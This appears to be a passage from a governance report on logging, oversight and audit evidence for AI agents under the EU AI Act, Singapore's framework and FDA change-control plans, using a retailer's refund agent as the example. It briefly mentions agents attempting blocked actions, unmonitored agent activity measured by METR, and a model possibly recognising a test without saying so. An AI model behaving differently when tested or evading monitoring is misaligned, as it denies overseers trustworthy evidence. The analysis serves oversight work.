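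Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) lists three purposes the logs must serve: helping to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the deployer monitor the system in use.

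Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers (SpringLex, 2024). Other laws, such as those on personal data, can change the period.

Keeping logs for six months is enough for the retailer's 120-day sampled review of refunds, but too short for evidence about rare failures. Supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 on wrong deletions takes 600 days without one, so a deployer that erased its logs after six months would have lost most of the evidence by the time it needed to present it. Article 12 requires traceability suited to the system's purpose, but doesn't require hash chains or any other way for an outsider to detect edits.

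Singapore's framework goes further and recommends that organisations make it impossible to delete the records of an agent's failures. In one of its case studies, a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, writes each step, including the actions that the system blocked, to a ledger that outsiders can verify. Those blocked actions are near misses, so an auditor could learn from the ledger how often the agent attempts something it shouldn't, even if no wrong payment goes through.

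Article 72 of the EU Act requires providers to follow a plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The regulation did not postpone this article, but it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the article probably has little effect until the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The European Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for the plan, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Providers can therefore design monitoring that fits their own systems, but authorities may find it harder to compare evidence between providers.

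### Whether evidence can loosen a control

Article 14 of the EU Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Evidence that errors are rare could support an argument for lighter oversight. But removing an approval step also makes the system more autonomous, which on a plain reading requires stronger oversight. The retailer would have to show that the lower risk outweighs the greater autonomy, and the Act sets no number of error-free cases that would be enough to show this.

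A deployer has even less freedom, because Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions for a recruitment agent require a person to confirm every rejection, an employer can't drop that step just because 3,000 rejections in a row were correct. The employer would have to persuade the provider to change the instructions.

Singapore's framework comes closer to the retailer's plan. It recommends that organisations roll agents out gradually, starting with trained users, safer tools or lower-risk systems. In October 2025 GovTech, the government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents for its own employees only, who could use them on low-risk systems and without outside tool servers. In a second phase, GovTech is extending access to other agencies, and later to contractors. It also let users run agents in isolated environments, where the agents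 can run some commands without constantly asking for approval.

Two companies in the framework's case studies expect to relax controls later. Dayos, which automates business software, sorts its IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. An engineer approves the next 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. Dayos plans to reconsider some of that 10% once better safeguards have worked in real use. Stability Solutions has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public agent, and expects to stop as the agent becomes safer and more reliable.

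These accounts show that organisations want to loosen controls based on evidence, but none gives an error rate or number of cases that would trigger the change. The framework does suggest auditing the people who approve actions, for example by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. It notes that a low rate of overruling may mean that reviewers are approving actions without properly checking them, so the rate alone doesn't prove that the agent is good.

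The framework would also require the retailer to justify relaxing controls on refunds first. It lists payments, along with permanent deletion, as irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. But it also describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, which fits the retailer's $100 cap. The retailer would have to argue that it can afford to lose the money even if it can't recover it.

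### Changes approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the changes a manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company makes software for finding fractures on X-rays. It could plan to retrain the software on images from a new scanner, specify the accuracy the new version must reach on a fixed set of cases, and assess whether the change might make the software worse for children. The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

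The plan doesn't cover every change the company may want to make later. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. The plan relaxes only the FDA's review of each update, so a doctor who has to check the software's findings still has to do so.

Under the EU Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn after sale, Article 43(4) says that changes the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes the provider planned for in the first assessment. That exclusion may cover a planned replacement of a language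 model with its supplier's new release, even though a model replaced in this way isn't obviously a system that continues to learn.

The important difference is that the FDA has to review the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas in the EU, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems among the uses in Annex III. Providers of the other Annex III systems assess themselves. The provider of a recruitment agent could therefore write and approve its own list of acceptable changes, and no outsider would examine the list unless an authority later asked to see it.

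The transitional rules also give providers a reason to avoid changes. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, other units of the same model can stay on sale without meeting them as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change makes all the requirements apply. This spares providers from redoing finished work, but it could also make them hesitate to release an update that would make a system safer.

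Singapore's framework lets the organisation decide how much review a change needs. Small changes to an agent's instructions may need only a light review, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. This treats loosening a control like replacing the model, which makes sense because either can invalidate the existing evidence.

The retailer could write its accountant a plan with the FDA's three parts. For the provider's next model release, the retailer would name the change, commit to replaying 3,000 old requests and require that the replay produce no new bad refunds, and estimate the losses if the replay missed a problem. If the accountant agreed to the plan beforehand, the retailer couldn't choose an easier test after seeing the results.

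### Who checks, and what access they need

| Who checks | What they can establish themselves | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer | Whether a refund was owed, and whether an employee approved it | Notice of model changes, known weaknesses and server faults |
| The model provider | Which release answered a request, and whether the servers worked properly | The outcomes of refunds, some of them weeks later |
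| An independent auditor | Whether the claims of the other two match the records | Raw logs, bank records, a free choice of cases, and access to test the model |

The retailer knows the most about its refunds, but it benefits from a favourable result. An outside accountant is more independent, even if the retailer pays the bill.

An independent accountant still needs enough access to choose which refunds to check. If the retailer picks the 300, it can leave out the bad ones, and a clean result proves nothing. The accountant should instead draw them at random from the bank's list of payments. Finding that an employee approved all 300 would then support the claim that at most 1 in 100 payments went out unapproved. The accountant should also choose the planted mistakes and keep the answers secret. Personal data makes full access harder to grant, but the accountant could start with records that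 omit customers' messages, then request the full text for the sampled cases.

An auditor of the model needs access that no customer has. METR, for example, worked out how much of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents went unmonitored, which OpenAI's customers could not have done from their own logs. An auditor also needs to be able to return later and check any fixes.

A deployer can show that its reference set gave similar results in two tests, but not that the model stayed the same between them, since the provider may change its servers without notice. It also can't show what the model's internal activity looked like, whether the model recognised a test without writing that it had, or what reasoning the provider withheld. Collecting more refund records doesn't provide the missing evidence.

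Once the European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems begin, some deployers will have a legal right to help from their suppliers. If a company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, it will become the system's new provider, and the original provider will have to help it, including by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider will not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The provider of a high-risk system will also need a written agreement with the suppliers of its model or tools, setting out the information and technical access it needs.

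These rights belong to providers of high-risk systems, so the retailer would have to negotiate similar terms for its refund agent. Singapore's framework suggests asking suppliers to disclose what an agent can do and how it handles data, to log its tool calls and to give each agent its own identity. If a supplier refuses, the organisation can find another way to get the information or give the agent less to do. The drug company MSD takes the second approach by default, restricting the agents built into its suppliers' software to that software.

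The retailer can also word its claim to match what it can prove. For example, it can claim that bad refunds will cost less than $125 a day, which depends mainly on payments, inspections and caps that the retailer controls and an accountant can check. A claim that the model will not be deceived would depend on facts about the model that only the provider could investigate.
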